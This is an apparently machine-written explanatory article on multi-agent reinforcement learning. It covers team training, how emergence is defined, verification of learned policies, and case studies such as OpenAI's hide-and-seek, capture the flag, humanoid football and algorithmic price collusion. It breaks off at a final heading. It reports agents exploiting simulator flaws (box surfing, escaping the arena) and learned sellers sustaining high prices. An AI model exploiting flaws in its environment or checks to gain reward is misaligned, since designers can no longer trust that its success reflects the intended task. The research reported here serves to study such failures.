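# Emergent strategies in multi-agent reinforcement learning and the verification of learned team policies

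## How agents are trained as a team, and what it means to verify them

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is any program that takes in readings and chooses actions, such as the software that flies a drone. Verification is the attempt to prove that a system behaves as its designers require. It was developed for ordinary software and hardware, but it is also needed when someone wants to deploy a trained team and must know beforehand what it will do.

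Suppose three drones must photograph every part of a field without colliding. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the drones' positions and speeds, their battery charge, the wind, and which patches of ground they have already photographed. Each drone receives only part of this information as its *observation*, say its own position and charge plus anything within thirty metres. It then picks an *action*: north, south, east, west or hover. After every step, a formula the designers wrote produces a *reward*, one number for the whole team, perhaps +1 for each newly photographed patch and −100 for a collision. A drone's *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes or remembers to an action, and the three policies together are the *joint policy*. Each policy is usually a neural network, and training sets its many numerical weights, which nobody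 chooses by hand.

### The decision problem

The usual model of such a team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and the actions. "Partially observable" and "decentralized" mean each agent has a limited view and acts on that view alone. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines the model with nine components, ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩.

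| Symbol | Meaning | In the drone example |
|---|---|---|
| I | the set of agents | the three drones |
| S | the possible states, with probabilities for the starting one | positions, speeds, charge, wind, photographed patches |
| Aᵢ | the actions open to agent i | north, south, east, west, hover |
| T(s, a, s′) | the probability that the joint action a turns state s into s′ | how motors and gusts move the drones |
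| R(s, a) | the reward the team receives | +1 per new patch, −100 per collision |
| Ωᵢ | the observations agent i can receive | own position and charge, objects within thirty metres |
| O(a, s′, o) | the probability of the joint observation o once a has led to s′ | sensor noise |
| H | the horizon, or number of steps | the length of the flight |
| γ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1 | how much less a later patch counts |

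The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … up to the horizon. With γ = 0.99, a patch photographed after a hundred steps adds about 0.37 to the return instead of 1. Wind and sensors make the return random, so training maximises its average, called the value of the joint policy. All the agents share this value, so a drone loses nothing by giving way to another if the team gains.

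Agent i's policy πᵢ maps its history hᵢ, the record of its own past actions and observations, to an action or to probabilities over actions. Some policies use only the latest observation instead. Amato notes that these can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history. For example, a drone without memory cannot tell which ground it has already covered unless its sensors reveal it.

Finding the best joint policy by brute force is infeasible. Even if the example is cut down to four steps and two possible observations, "something near" and "nothing near", a drone can have 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 different observation histories. With five actions for each history, one drone has 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, possible policies, and three drones have about 3 × 10³¹ joint policies. In the worst case, the difficulty of solving a Dec-POMDP exactly grows doubly exponentially with its size, so researchers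 settle for learning a good joint policy from simulated experience.

A single shared reward no longer fits once there is an opponent. The more general model is the partially observable Markov game, in which each agent can have its own reward function.

### Training together, acting apart

Training mostly happens in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can use information that no drone will have in the air. This approach is called centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE). *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) calls it the dominant coordination model in current research and applications. Amato also calls it the most common approach, but says nobody seems to have defined it formally. He uses the term broadly, for any training in which the algorithm uses information or coordination that the agents lack when they act.

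One common version gives each drone two networks. The policy network receives only what the drone observes and remembers. The second network, the critic, receives the full simulated state and estimates the team's expected return from that state. The algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make a manoeuvre more likely in similar circumstances if it turns out better than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it turns out worse. After training, the drones need only their policy networks to fly.

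In another version, value decomposition, each drone's network scores that drone's actions, and the networks are trained so that the scores add up to the team's return. In flight, each drone takes its highest-scoring action. Adding the scores limits what the team can learn. Amato explains that a broader family of such methods should fail where the right action for one agent depends on what another is doing at the same moment.

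According to Amato, critics with and without central information are equivalent in theory under mild assumptions and often perform similarly in practice, so more central information does not necessarily make a better team.

Many teams also use *parameter sharing*: all agents run copies of one network, so they share any flaw in it. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) explains that this helps because every agent's experience trains the same weights, so three drones supply three times the data per update. Amato points out that the copies still act differently when their histories differ, and designers can add an identifying number to each agent's input so that the copies can specialise. The guidelines' warning that matching agents will behave identically, a drawback where the task calls for complex coordination, is therefore a little too strong.

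*Self-play* is training in which agents play with or against copies of themselves, past versions of themselves, or the partners they are learning alongside. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) observes that in competitive games, parameter sharing with an identifying number for each agent amounts to the simplest kind of self-play. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe a more elaborate loop in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithm keeps a population of policies, trains a new one against opponents drawn from that population, adds the result, measures how well all of them perform, and adjusts how it will draw opponents in the next round. Keeping old opponents matters in games like rock-paper-scissors, where a policy that beats its predecessor may lose to an older one. Self-play has produced superhuman play in Go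 and chess, but it takes a lot of computation and can settle on a mediocre strategy.

In all these schemes, the other two drones are part of each drone's environment, like the wind. If their policies stayed fixed, the drone would have an ordinary single-agent problem with a fixed solution. But they are learning too, so the consequences of an action in a given situation change during training, and estimates based on earlier experience become outdated. Researchers call this nonstationarity, and it may prevent some algorithms from ever converging.

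When training does settle, a drone's estimate of how good an action is depends on what the other drones were doing while it learned. Suppose two drones are flying head-on. Both veering left works as well as both veering right, but they crash if one veers left and the other right. Two separate training runs can end in opposite *conventions*, each of which works between drones from the same run but causes a crash when drones from different runs meet. Even within one run, a drone that scores only its own actions may rate left and right equally, in which case its scores can't be used to predict which way its partner will go.

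### What counts as an emergent strategy

An *emergent strategy* is a pattern of team behaviour that recurs from episode to episode, takes more than one agent to show, and that no line of the reward function or the code specifies. Three drones that divide a field into sectors have an emergent strategy if they are rewarded only for new patches. Keeping their distance from each other would not count if the reward function punished collisions. One drone's learned habit of flying in spirals would not count either, because it involves a single agent, nor would a tangle that happened only once.

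"Specifies" has to mean "states" here. If it also covered whatever follows from the reward, the simulator and the learning algorithm, no pattern would count as emergent, because in a sense everything a trained team does follows from them.

The insistence on the team has support elsewhere. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines emergent behaviours as those that a whole exhibits and none of its parts exhibits when viewed individually, and it sets aside skills that single agents pick up in company, such as tool use. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, offer a formula. Let F be a specification that returns true or false for any behaviour. Then a property is emergent when

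F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(π_N),

that is, when the verdict on the joint policy π differs from the verdict one gets by checking the N agents separately and requiring all of them to pass. This can go either way. A team may cover a field that no member could cover alone, or it may fail although every member passes. For the second kind Altmann and colleagues built a small grid world in which two agents must pass through a bottleneck to reach targets on opposite sides. Each agent's observation held its own position and that of its nearest target, and nothing about the other agent. Run together, the agents performed noticeably worse, whether they had learned their policies or computed them with a route planner.

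The formula is precise, but it detects emergence only when the joint check and the separate checks give different results. If all the checks come out true, it would not detect the drones' division into sectors, which an engineer would certainly want to know about.

People who call a strategy emergent often fail to distinguish three meanings: that it was *not specified*, *not predicted* or *not wanted*. The first is a claim about the text of the reward and the code, the second about what certain people expected at a certain time, and the third about somebody's preferences. Any of these can hold without the others. Most engineers would foresee the division into sectors and be glad of it. If a careless reward counted every photograph instead of every new patch, a drone might photograph the same spot all day, which would be unwanted even though it was exactly the behavior being rewarded. In *Emergent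 Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) rewarded simulated hide-and-seek players based only on who could see whom, and two further rounds of strategy appeared after the researchers had expected the contest to end.

At the end of the 1990s, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère thought that surprise should be part of the definition of emergence. Their test, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, requires the designer to describe local interactions in one language and an observer to describe the global behaviour in another, and the link between the two must not be obvious to the observer. They applied it to simulated birds programmed to avoid crowding, match their neighbours' heading and stay near the neighbours' average position. The resulting flocks passed in 1987, but they conceded that one could argue the flocks no longer passed by the time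 of writing, because programmers had grown used to the technique.

Ferris, in the 2017 conference paper *Emergence as a Subject of Research, Research Methods, and Engineering Knowledge*, treats that kind of shift as a defect. If "emergent" means unexpected, the term covers fewer behaviours each time somebody learns something, and a behaviour is no longer emergent when a second team shows it, even though the behaviour itself is the same. Defining the term by what is undesired is no better, since people may disagree about what is undesired. *Types and Forms of Emergence* likewise allows for emergence that is intentional and predictable, and treats unforeseeable failures as one special, undesirable form.

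Ferris's position is stronger, at least for engineering purposes. Prediction is still worth tracking separately, and Ronald and colleagues point to an honest method, in which researchers who want to claim surprise write down their expectations before they run the system.

### Properties, proofs and tests

Verifying a team starts with a *property*, a precise statement about its behaviour. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, for instance that no two drones come within one metre of each other. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that every patch gets photographed. A team needs both, because drones that never take off satisfy the safety property but photograph nothing.

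*Formal Specification*, a set of lecture slides by Tripakis (2019), explains that a safety violation has a finite error trace, while a liveness violation has an infinite one. A recording that ends when two drones touch is enough to show that they violated the requirement never to collide. No recording can show that a team violated the requirement to reach every patch eventually, because a team that has missed a patch for an hour might still reach it in the next minute. If the team must reach every patch within forty minutes, however, the requirement becomes a safety property, because a recording can show that the team missed the deadline. Real missions nearly always have deadlines, so much of what sounds like liveness is actually safety.

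Safety and liveness also require different kinds of proof. To prove safety, one looks for an invariant, which is a set of states that includes every starting state, includes no collisions, and cannot be left by taking a step. To prove liveness, one looks for a quantity, such as the number of patches left, that must keep falling but cannot fall forever.

*Testing* checks a sample of cases, while *formal verification* proves that a property holds in every case covered by a stated model. If the true collision rate were three in a thousand, a thousand independent test flights would still all pass without a collision about one time in twenty. Any rate estimated from the tests also holds only for flights in similar conditions. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) argue for proofs because empirical validation alone cannot rule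 out failures that come from rare conditions, a shift in circumstances or interaction. They define the safety of a trained policy over whole trajectories, so a system that starts from any state in a given set must never enter an unsafe state. Checking single decisions is not enough, since small errors can build up over a long flight.

Proving a property of even a single network can take a prohibitive amount of computation, and the proof holds only for the modeled system. Marzari and colleagues note that most current methods assume the physical dynamics are known or closely approximated, whereas real systems face disturbances and changing conditions. For a team, the model must also specify how the other agents behave. One can rarely prove that a drone will never collide whatever the other drones do, but may be able to prove it on the assumption that the others follow certain policies or stay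 within certain limits.

That condition matters most for armed and defence drone teams. In training, a drone's partners and its enemy usually come from the same simulator, and often from the same training run. In the field, its partner may be another manufacturer's drone, a drone running last year's software or a human pilot, and the team may have lost two of its six members. The enemy also has good reason to look for behaviour that the simulator never contained. Tests with familiar partners are weak evidence of how a team will perform in these conditions, so researchers also use cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. A proof still holds in the field only if its model allowed for the new partners and enemy. Marzari and colleagues warn that allowing for strategic opponents changes both what verification means and whether it is feasible. If an armed drone's partners do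 not follow the conventions it learned, it may shoot at its own side or at a bystander.

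## How competition produced tool use in hide-and-seek

In 2019 OpenAI published a hide-and-seek game that researchers were still returning to in 2026. Baker and colleagues watched the players learn to build forts, climb ramps and ride on boxes. The game is a useful case to study closely because it is simple enough to explain in full and the team said which strategies it had not expected.

### The game and its rewards

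Each team has one to three agents, which play in a simulated square arena 18 metres across. The arena has randomly placed rooms and walls, three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps. At least three of the boxes are long enough to serve as barriers. Agents are spheres that can move, turn, grab a nearby object and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Agents see within a 135-degree cone in front of them, unless something blocks the view, and also have 30 range sensors spaced around their bodies.

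A game, or episode, lasts 240 steps. During the first 40 per cent, the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and no agent receives a reward. After that, the hiders receive +1 when all of them are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. The only other reward term is a penalty of −10 for straying too far outside the arena, so agents receive no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

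All agents shared one network and trained by self-play, with a critic that received information about the whole arena. Runs with a separate network for each agent also went through every phase described below, but needed more games. When the critic received only what the agent could see, training on the same computing budget never got past the phase in which seekers use ramps. Amato notes that critics with and without central information often perform alike, but they did not here.

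### Six phases

At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them, both clumsily. Hiders in the open were easy to spot, so they benefited from anything that blocked the seekers' view. After about 25 million games, the hiders were using the preparation phase to drag boxes together or against walls and lock them in place. This gave them a fort that no seeker could enter and made chasing nearly useless. The seekers needed another 75 million games to learn to push a ramp up to the fort, climb it and jump in. Within 10 million more, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building the fort.

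No new strategy appeared for about the next 270 million games. After about 380 million games in total, the seekers began to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp onto the box, and ride the box across the arena to the fort. Baker and colleagues call this *box surfing*. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* dates it slightly later, at almost 390 million games, and puts the last phase, in which the hiders locked every box before building their shelter, at 458 million.

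Each strategy changed what the other side had to learn. A ramp is useless to seekers while hiders stand in the open, but it becomes the most useful object in the arena once hiders build forts, even though the reward formula and the physics stay the same. An *autocurriculum* is a sequence of new tasks that agents create for one another in this way. Baker and colleagues took the term from work led by Joel Leibo at DeepMind and compared the process to evolutionary arms races between species. Self-play helps because the opponents are always at about the right level. Seekers who met expert fort-builders in their first game would hardly ever earn a reward, so they would have little to learn from.

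Agents sometimes act in unusual ways by chance, and training reinforces the actions that increase their reward. The training algorithm has no separate mechanism for finding new strategies. *AutoDIME* (2022), which used a simpler version of the game, notes that discovery depends on an agent happening to handle an object in a useful way, which is less likely in a larger arena. This dependence on chance probably explains the uneven gaps between phases. To discover ramp use, a seeker had to fetch a ramp, set it against the right wall and climb over, whereas the hiders could already drag and lock objects and only had to do the same to ramps.

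Surfing took longest to emerge, and it relied on a quirk of the simulator. Seekers needed a ramp to climb onto a box, but they could still climb ramps that the hiders had locked. The simulator let an agent apply a force to itself even when it wasn't touching the ground. Grabbing a box bound the seeker to it, so a seeker standing on a box could grab it, push itself along, and move the box too. A person standing on a crate can't do this, because they would need something outside the crate to push against.

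Finding a counter-strategy did not always bring a team's reward back up. The hiders' reward kept falling after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time before locking them all.

### What the result depended on

The progression needed a lot of computation. *Batch size* is the amount of experience used for each adjustment of the network's weights. With the default batch of 64,000 chunks of ten steps each, a network of 1.6 million weights reached ramp defence after 132.3 million games and 34 hours. (The paper's narrative puts that phase at about 110 million games, so the phase boundaries are approximate.) Halving the batch to 32,000 barely changed the number of games required. Baker and colleagues write that training never converged at 16,000 and 8,000, while OpenAI's web page on the experiment reports only that these runs never reached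 ramp defence in the allotted number of games. A laboratory with a smaller budget could therefore have run the same game and concluded that it produced nothing beyond forts and perhaps ramps.

The arena mattered too. Baker and colleagues reduced the randomness step by step while keeping the batch size constant.

| Agents per side | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Phases reached |
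|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

They conclude that randomisation helps strategies emerge, but the table supports only a narrower claim, that walls clearly mattered and, without them, so did varying the size of the teams. Every setting that fell short of six phases had no walls, and fixing the number and shape of the boxes did not change the number of phases. In two of the settings without walls, the hiders learned to run away behind a box that they carried as a shield, which is a different strategy rather than an earlier stage of the same progression. Other design choices, such as giving each agent its own lock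 instead of a team lock, could drastically increase the number of games needed.

The published curves average three training runs, too few to show how often another run would produce the same result. Later work has mostly tested the early phases, in a *quadrant* version of the game with a single room in one corner. In *AutoDIME*, two hiders and two seekers quickly learned to chase and to build forts under all conditions, but they sometimes reached ramp use and ramp defence only with the help of a "teacher", a program that chose which arenas they practised in. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) also reports fort building and ramp use in the quadrant, using a method in which agents practise from selected mid-game positions. In a third paper, *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*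 (2023), the researchers departed from the original setup by leading the agents through four hand-designed levels of difficulty, so the paper can't show whether competition alone would have produced the sequence.

### What the agents had learned

All six phases appeared even with one hider against one seeker, so the progression needed an opponent but no teammate. On a strict definition of emergence, much of the tool use is an individual skill that agents learned in the presence of other agents.

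Teammates also cooperated. When hiders built a shelter, each often fetched its own box. During preparation, teams of two hiders locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. These are modest gains for two or three times as many agents. The quadrant game gives a better example of cooperation. While one hider dragged the ramp into the room, the other pulled a box out of a corner and passed it to its teammate, and the two then sealed the doors.

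To test whether the skills carried over to other tasks, Baker and colleagues trained the hide-and-seek networks further on five new tasks. They compared them with networks that started from random weights and with networks pretrained by *count-based exploration*, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely been in. The hide-and-seek networks did slightly better at locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the exploration networks at remembering how many boxes had gone behind a wall. The fifth task, building a shelter around a cylinder, was the most similar to what hiders do, but the hide-and-seek networks learned it a little more slowly than the random networks and reached the same final performance.

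Networks from the first phase, before any tool use, did about as well as later networks on tasks that involved moving objects. Memory improved, and the final networks scored 20 per cent higher than first-phase networks on lock-and-return. The researchers think the skills were too entangled with the rest of the game to be reused easily. Within the game, the policies held up better, and the hiders' reward fell only gradually when the researchers used four to six hiders, or three or four ramps. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution can, or to give them an animal's ability to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. Judging by the transfer results, these agents were fitted to one niche.

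Competition still led the agents to more purposeful behaviour than curiosity did. Agents trained by count-based exploration moved boxes a good deal when the count covered only the boxes' positions, but much less when it covered everything the agents could observe. A designer using that method has to choose the interesting quantities by hand, whereas in hide-and-seek the opponent's behaviour determines which ones matter.

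*AgentGarten* (2026) repeated the game with a pretrained model that already had general knowledge of objects and tools from web data. One hider and one seeker see only generated images of the arena, act by writing short Python programs, and add lessons to a written "playbook" after each round of five games. Hiders built a shelter by the fourth round and seekers crossed a wall with a ramp by the tenth, or within about 20 and 50 games. The paper rightly warns against calculating a speedup from these figures and the millions of games played in 2019, since the earlier agents had to discover from nothing what a ramp does. The playbook may be the more interesting difference for predicting what an agent will do next, because a person can read it, unlike the earlier agents' 1.6 million weights. However, reading a lesson does not settle how the model will apply it.

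### Growing skill or finding flaws

Baker and colleagues suggest that self-play with simple rules, in a sufficiently complex environment, could lead to "open-ended growth in complexity". The six phases are some evidence for that, since each built on the ones before. But the authors concede that the strategies available in this arena are bounded and that agents will probably not get beyond the sixth phase. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) makes the general point that, in theory, only the environment and the agents' capacity to learn limit the innovation an autocurriculum can produce. In hide-and-seek, the environment was the limit, because a seeker has little left to use once the hiders have locked every box and ramp.

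The experiment also looks like an automated search for mistakes in a simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprises from machine learning, lists it among cases of agents breaking their training environment. In an early build the arena had no boundary, and the hiders learned to grab a movable wall and run backwards indefinitely, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The designers added outer walls and the penalty for leaving. Hiders later found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it went through the outer wall and out of the game. Box surfing was another such case, possible because the simulator let agents push themselves without touching the ground. If it had required ground contact, phases five and six would presumably never have happened.

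Flaw-finding doesn't explain all of the strategies, however, because forts, ramps and ramp defence used the objects as the designers intended. The same search produced both these strategies and the exploits. The training algorithm reinforces actions based only on the reward that followed them, and only the designers' intentions distinguish a clever use of a ramp from an abuse of the physics. More training will therefore not remove the exploits, and may well produce more of them.

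For drones this is a practical problem, because a strategy that relies on a simulator's mistake will fail in the air. Competition does not always make the problem worse. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained drones against each other with a sparse reward for winning the race. The drones learned to fly fast, near their physical limits, and to overtake and block opponents. The competitively trained policies transferred to real drones more reliably than policies trained alone in the same simulator with a reward for progress along the course. The competitively trained policies also coped to some degree with opponents they had not met in training.

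### What an analyst could have predicted at phase four

In phase four, the hiders locked the ramps at the edge of the arena and were safe in their forts. Baker and colleagues believed this would be the last phase. According to Quanta Magazine, none of the first four strategies had surprised them. Baker told the website Inverse that box surfing was probably what surprised the team most.

The researchers could not have predicted a new strategy from the usual measurements. A flat reward curve can mean that both teams have stopped improving, or that both are improving at the same rate. The researchers also tracked how far agents moved the boxes and ramps and how many objects they locked. These figures followed the phases quite well, but they show a change only once it is under way, and box movement rose only slightly when surfing emerged. Even someone who stopped the run at 300 million games,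 nearly three times as many as the first four phases took, would have reported ramp defence as the final strategy.

The team also failed to foresee behavior other than surfing. In one variant, the seekers earned points by eating food and the hiders lost the same number. The hiders used the preparation phase to push the immobile seekers into a corner and wall them in with long boxes, although the researchers had expected them to build a large fort around the food. Two hiders pushed while a third followed at a distance, ready to bring a box without blocking its partners' way out. This strategy exploited a rule that nobody had thought through, rather than an error in the physics. In another variant, food kept reappearing at new spots inside a central square. When the square's side was a fifth of the arena's, the hiders built a fort big enough to enclose the whole square. At a quarter, they ignored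 the food and built a small fort for themselves, which an analyst who had studied only the smaller square would have had no reason to expect.

Still, phase four already had everything that surfing required. Agents could climb the locked ramps, some boxes were unlocked, and the code let agents push themselves while off the ground. An analyst who asked what a seeker could still do with the unlocked boxes, and checked the answer against the simulator's code instead of intuitions about real boxes, might have worked out that surfing was possible. It was much harder to predict whether and when agents would learn it, because so much depended on batch size and walls.

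Freezing the hiders' policy and searching for any strategy that beats it would have been more promising. Ordinary self-play does not do this thoroughly. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) points out that it looks for the most robust strategies, not all the ways to beat a given opponent. Some researchers now design self-play to put pressure on policies. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) puts 32 simulated drivers in each scenario and assigns each a neutral or probing role for the episode. As the neutral drivers adapt, the probing drivers have to escalate to keep earning their reward.

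Trying to prove that the forts were safe could in principle also have exposed the gap. The property "if both ramps are locked at the edge, no seeker enters a closed fort" is false under the simulator's actual rules, because a seeker can enter by riding on a box. But an analyst who used a simplified model of the physics, in which agents can push only from the ground, might have proved the property and wrongly told the hiders' designers that the forts were safe.

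## Other team strategies that designers did not plan

Competition produced the strategies in hide-and-seek, but unplanned strategies can also arise between teammates, between rivals that both profit from competing less, and among agents that their designers meant to keep apart.

### Attack and defence in capture the flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents at DeepMind to play capture the flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two play for five minutes on a randomly generated map. A player picks up the opposing team's flag by touching it and scores by carrying it back to their own team's flag, provided that flag is at its base. Players can also tag an opponent, who drops any flag and reappears at base after a delay. Each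 agent sees only its own screen and cannot send messages to its teammate.

Agents that received a reward only for the result of the match learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore also rewarded 13 game events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, and adjusted the size of each reward automatically during training instead of fixing it by hand. They trained 30 agents in parallel, each with its own reward values for these events. From time to time, a weaker agent copied the network and reward values of a stronger one, with small random changes.

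The researchers cut matches into two-second pieces, and a program sorted them into 32 groups by features such as the distance to each base and whether a teammate was in view. Several groups matched tactics that human players use. Agents guarded their own base, waited in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, and followed a teammate who was carrying the flag. Following the flag carrier became common midway through the 450,000 training games and then mostly disappeared, while base defence increased towards the end. By then the agents' learned penalty for letting the opponents score had doubled.

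This is good evidence that the behaviours recurred, but weaker evidence of teamwork, because each piece describes the match from one agent's side. An agent guarding its base is part of a collective strategy only if its partner is attacking at the same time, which a count of one agent's behaviour can't show. Following a teammate does take two agents, but the agents largely gave up this tactic. Jaderberg and colleagues also report coordinated maze navigation, which appeared in the full agent but not in simplified versions.

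In tournaments with 40 human participants, a team of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per match than a team of two humans. Two professional game testers then practised against a fixed pair of agents. On a single complex map, they were winning consistently after six hours because they had charted the agents' preferred routes and learned to avoid them. When the map changed every match, they won only a quarter of the games. The testers could therefore predict the agents' behaviour fairly well from observation, but only on a map where they had already watched them play.

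### Passing in simulated football

In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) gave DeepMind's players humanoid bodies with 56 joints to control. The players first learned to move by imitating 105 minutes of recorded human movement. They then practised running, dribbling, shooting and kicking to a target, and finally played 45-second two-against-two matches. Teammates shared parameters, but neither had access to the other's observations or actions.

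A win earned +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. To make learning easier, the researchers added rewards for scoring, moving towards the ball and sending the ball towards the opponents' goal, and a penalty for conceding. They designed the two movement rewards to reward short-term progress, and neither directly encouraged coordination.

For roughly the first 24 hours of training, both players chased the ball. Later, one went for the ball while the other often ran upfield to receive a pass. Liu and colleagues measured this division of labour as the share of time in which exactly one player on the team was within two metres of the ball. This share fell during the first day and then rose above 0.85 over six weeks of training. By the end, 6 per cent of touches were passes, and about 40 per cent of those travelled more than ten metres.

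The split meant that the player who kept away from the ball gave up the reward for moving towards it. Presumably the extra goals and wins made up for this. Training may also have reduced the weight of that reward, since it adjusted the weights of the added rewards much as it did in capture the flag.

Good spacing could arise without either player paying much attention to the other, so the researchers ran controlled tests. They moved one object at a time to a random position and measured how much a player's action probabilities changed. After five hours of training, moving the ball had 40 times as much effect as moving the teammate, but by the end of training it had less than five times as much. In a second test, they placed one player near the ball, deep in its own half, with its teammate on one wing. Early in training, the player near the ball kicked towards the teammate's side less than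 half the time, and by the end it did so about 60 per cent of the time. The players had clearly learned to take account of each other, but 60 per cent is not much better than picking a side at random.

### Pricing algorithms that keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello found that two simulated competing sellers learned to keep prices high together. The sellers were not a team, since each received its own profit as its reward. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) rebuilt the experiment in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* and trained 1,024 pairs of sellers.

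In each period, both firms simultaneously choose one of 15 prices, and each unit costs them 1 to supply. Customers tend to favour the cheaper firm. If both charge about 1.473, neither could earn more in that period by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive price, or Nash equilibrium. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.925. Under the experiment's demand formula, each firm makes a profit of 0.22 per period at the competitive price and 0.34 at the monopoly price, so both gain if prices stay high. But each is tempted to undercut the other, because if one firm charges 1.925, the other can make about 0.41 by charging 1.66, leaving its rival with 0.20.

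The firms exchange no messages and see only each other's last price. Each learns by *Q-learning*, which here means filling in a table with 225 rows, one for every combination of last period's two prices, and 15 columns, one for every price it could charge next. An entry Q(s, p) estimates the long-run profit from charging p after the price pair s. After each period the firm updates the entry it has just used:

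Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, p′)],

where π is the profit it made, s′ is the new pair of prices, and the maximum is taken over the next price p′. The learning rate α is 0.15 and the discount factor δ is 0.95. The firms try many random prices at first and fewer as training goes on.

The rebuilt pairs averaged 0.67 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues had tested what kept prices high by forcing one trained firm to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its price too, and then both returned to the old level. The researchers interpreted this as punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable. Their interpretation matters legally because *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes a definition by the economist Harrington under which firms collude only if their strategies reward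 each other for keeping prices high and punish departures from those prices.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso saw the same pattern. The rival cut its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and 98 per cent of pairs returned to their earlier prices or repeating cycle of prices. But when they froze the tables and forced one firm to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, the rival still cut its price in 960 pairs. Epivent and Lambin had already found this response in the same environment. The cuts could still be punishment, since a punishment rule may respond to any departure from the agreed price.

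The return to high prices was also weak evidence. With frozen tables, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair, so the researchers could follow the path from all 225 starting points. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of firms, every path ended at the same prices or the same cycle, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Even when the tables were filled with random numbers, prices returned 70 per cent of the time, though they took nearly three times as long.

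Undercutting can be profitable if a firm does it well, which is the most serious problem for the punishment reading. A one-period cut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had reported. But the best possible plan against the rival's frozen table, which can include repeated deviations and takes each response into account, raised a firm's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. In five pairs trained until their policies stopped changing, as in the original experiment, the gain was 10.4 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the firms stop experimenting before they discover the profitable deviation. For these simple learners, that explanation fits the evidence better than deterrence does. It may not hold for other learners. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learning produces high prices with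 punishment and others under which it produces them without punishment.

High prices also depended on the two firms having trained together. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched frozen firms from different training runs, the average fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had let rematched firms keep learning, and those firms partly recovered, but only after tens of thousands more periods. That would take decades at one price change a day, or a few weeks at one a minute.

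Researchers disagree about how much of this would happen in a real market. With 200 possible prices instead of 15 and the same amount of training, the average fell to 0.23, so prices were lower but still above the competitive level. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* cites work in which Q-learning firms that explore enough do not collude at all, and it finds no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes the method as too slow to learn in a live market. It also cites a finding that 27 per cent of companies selling repricing software describe their algorithms as self-learning, although that label covers much more than Q-learning. Firms could train in a simulator and then deploy a fixed policy, but the rematching test suggests that such policies would not keep prices high against an opponent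 they had not trained with.

### Agents that were meant to work alone

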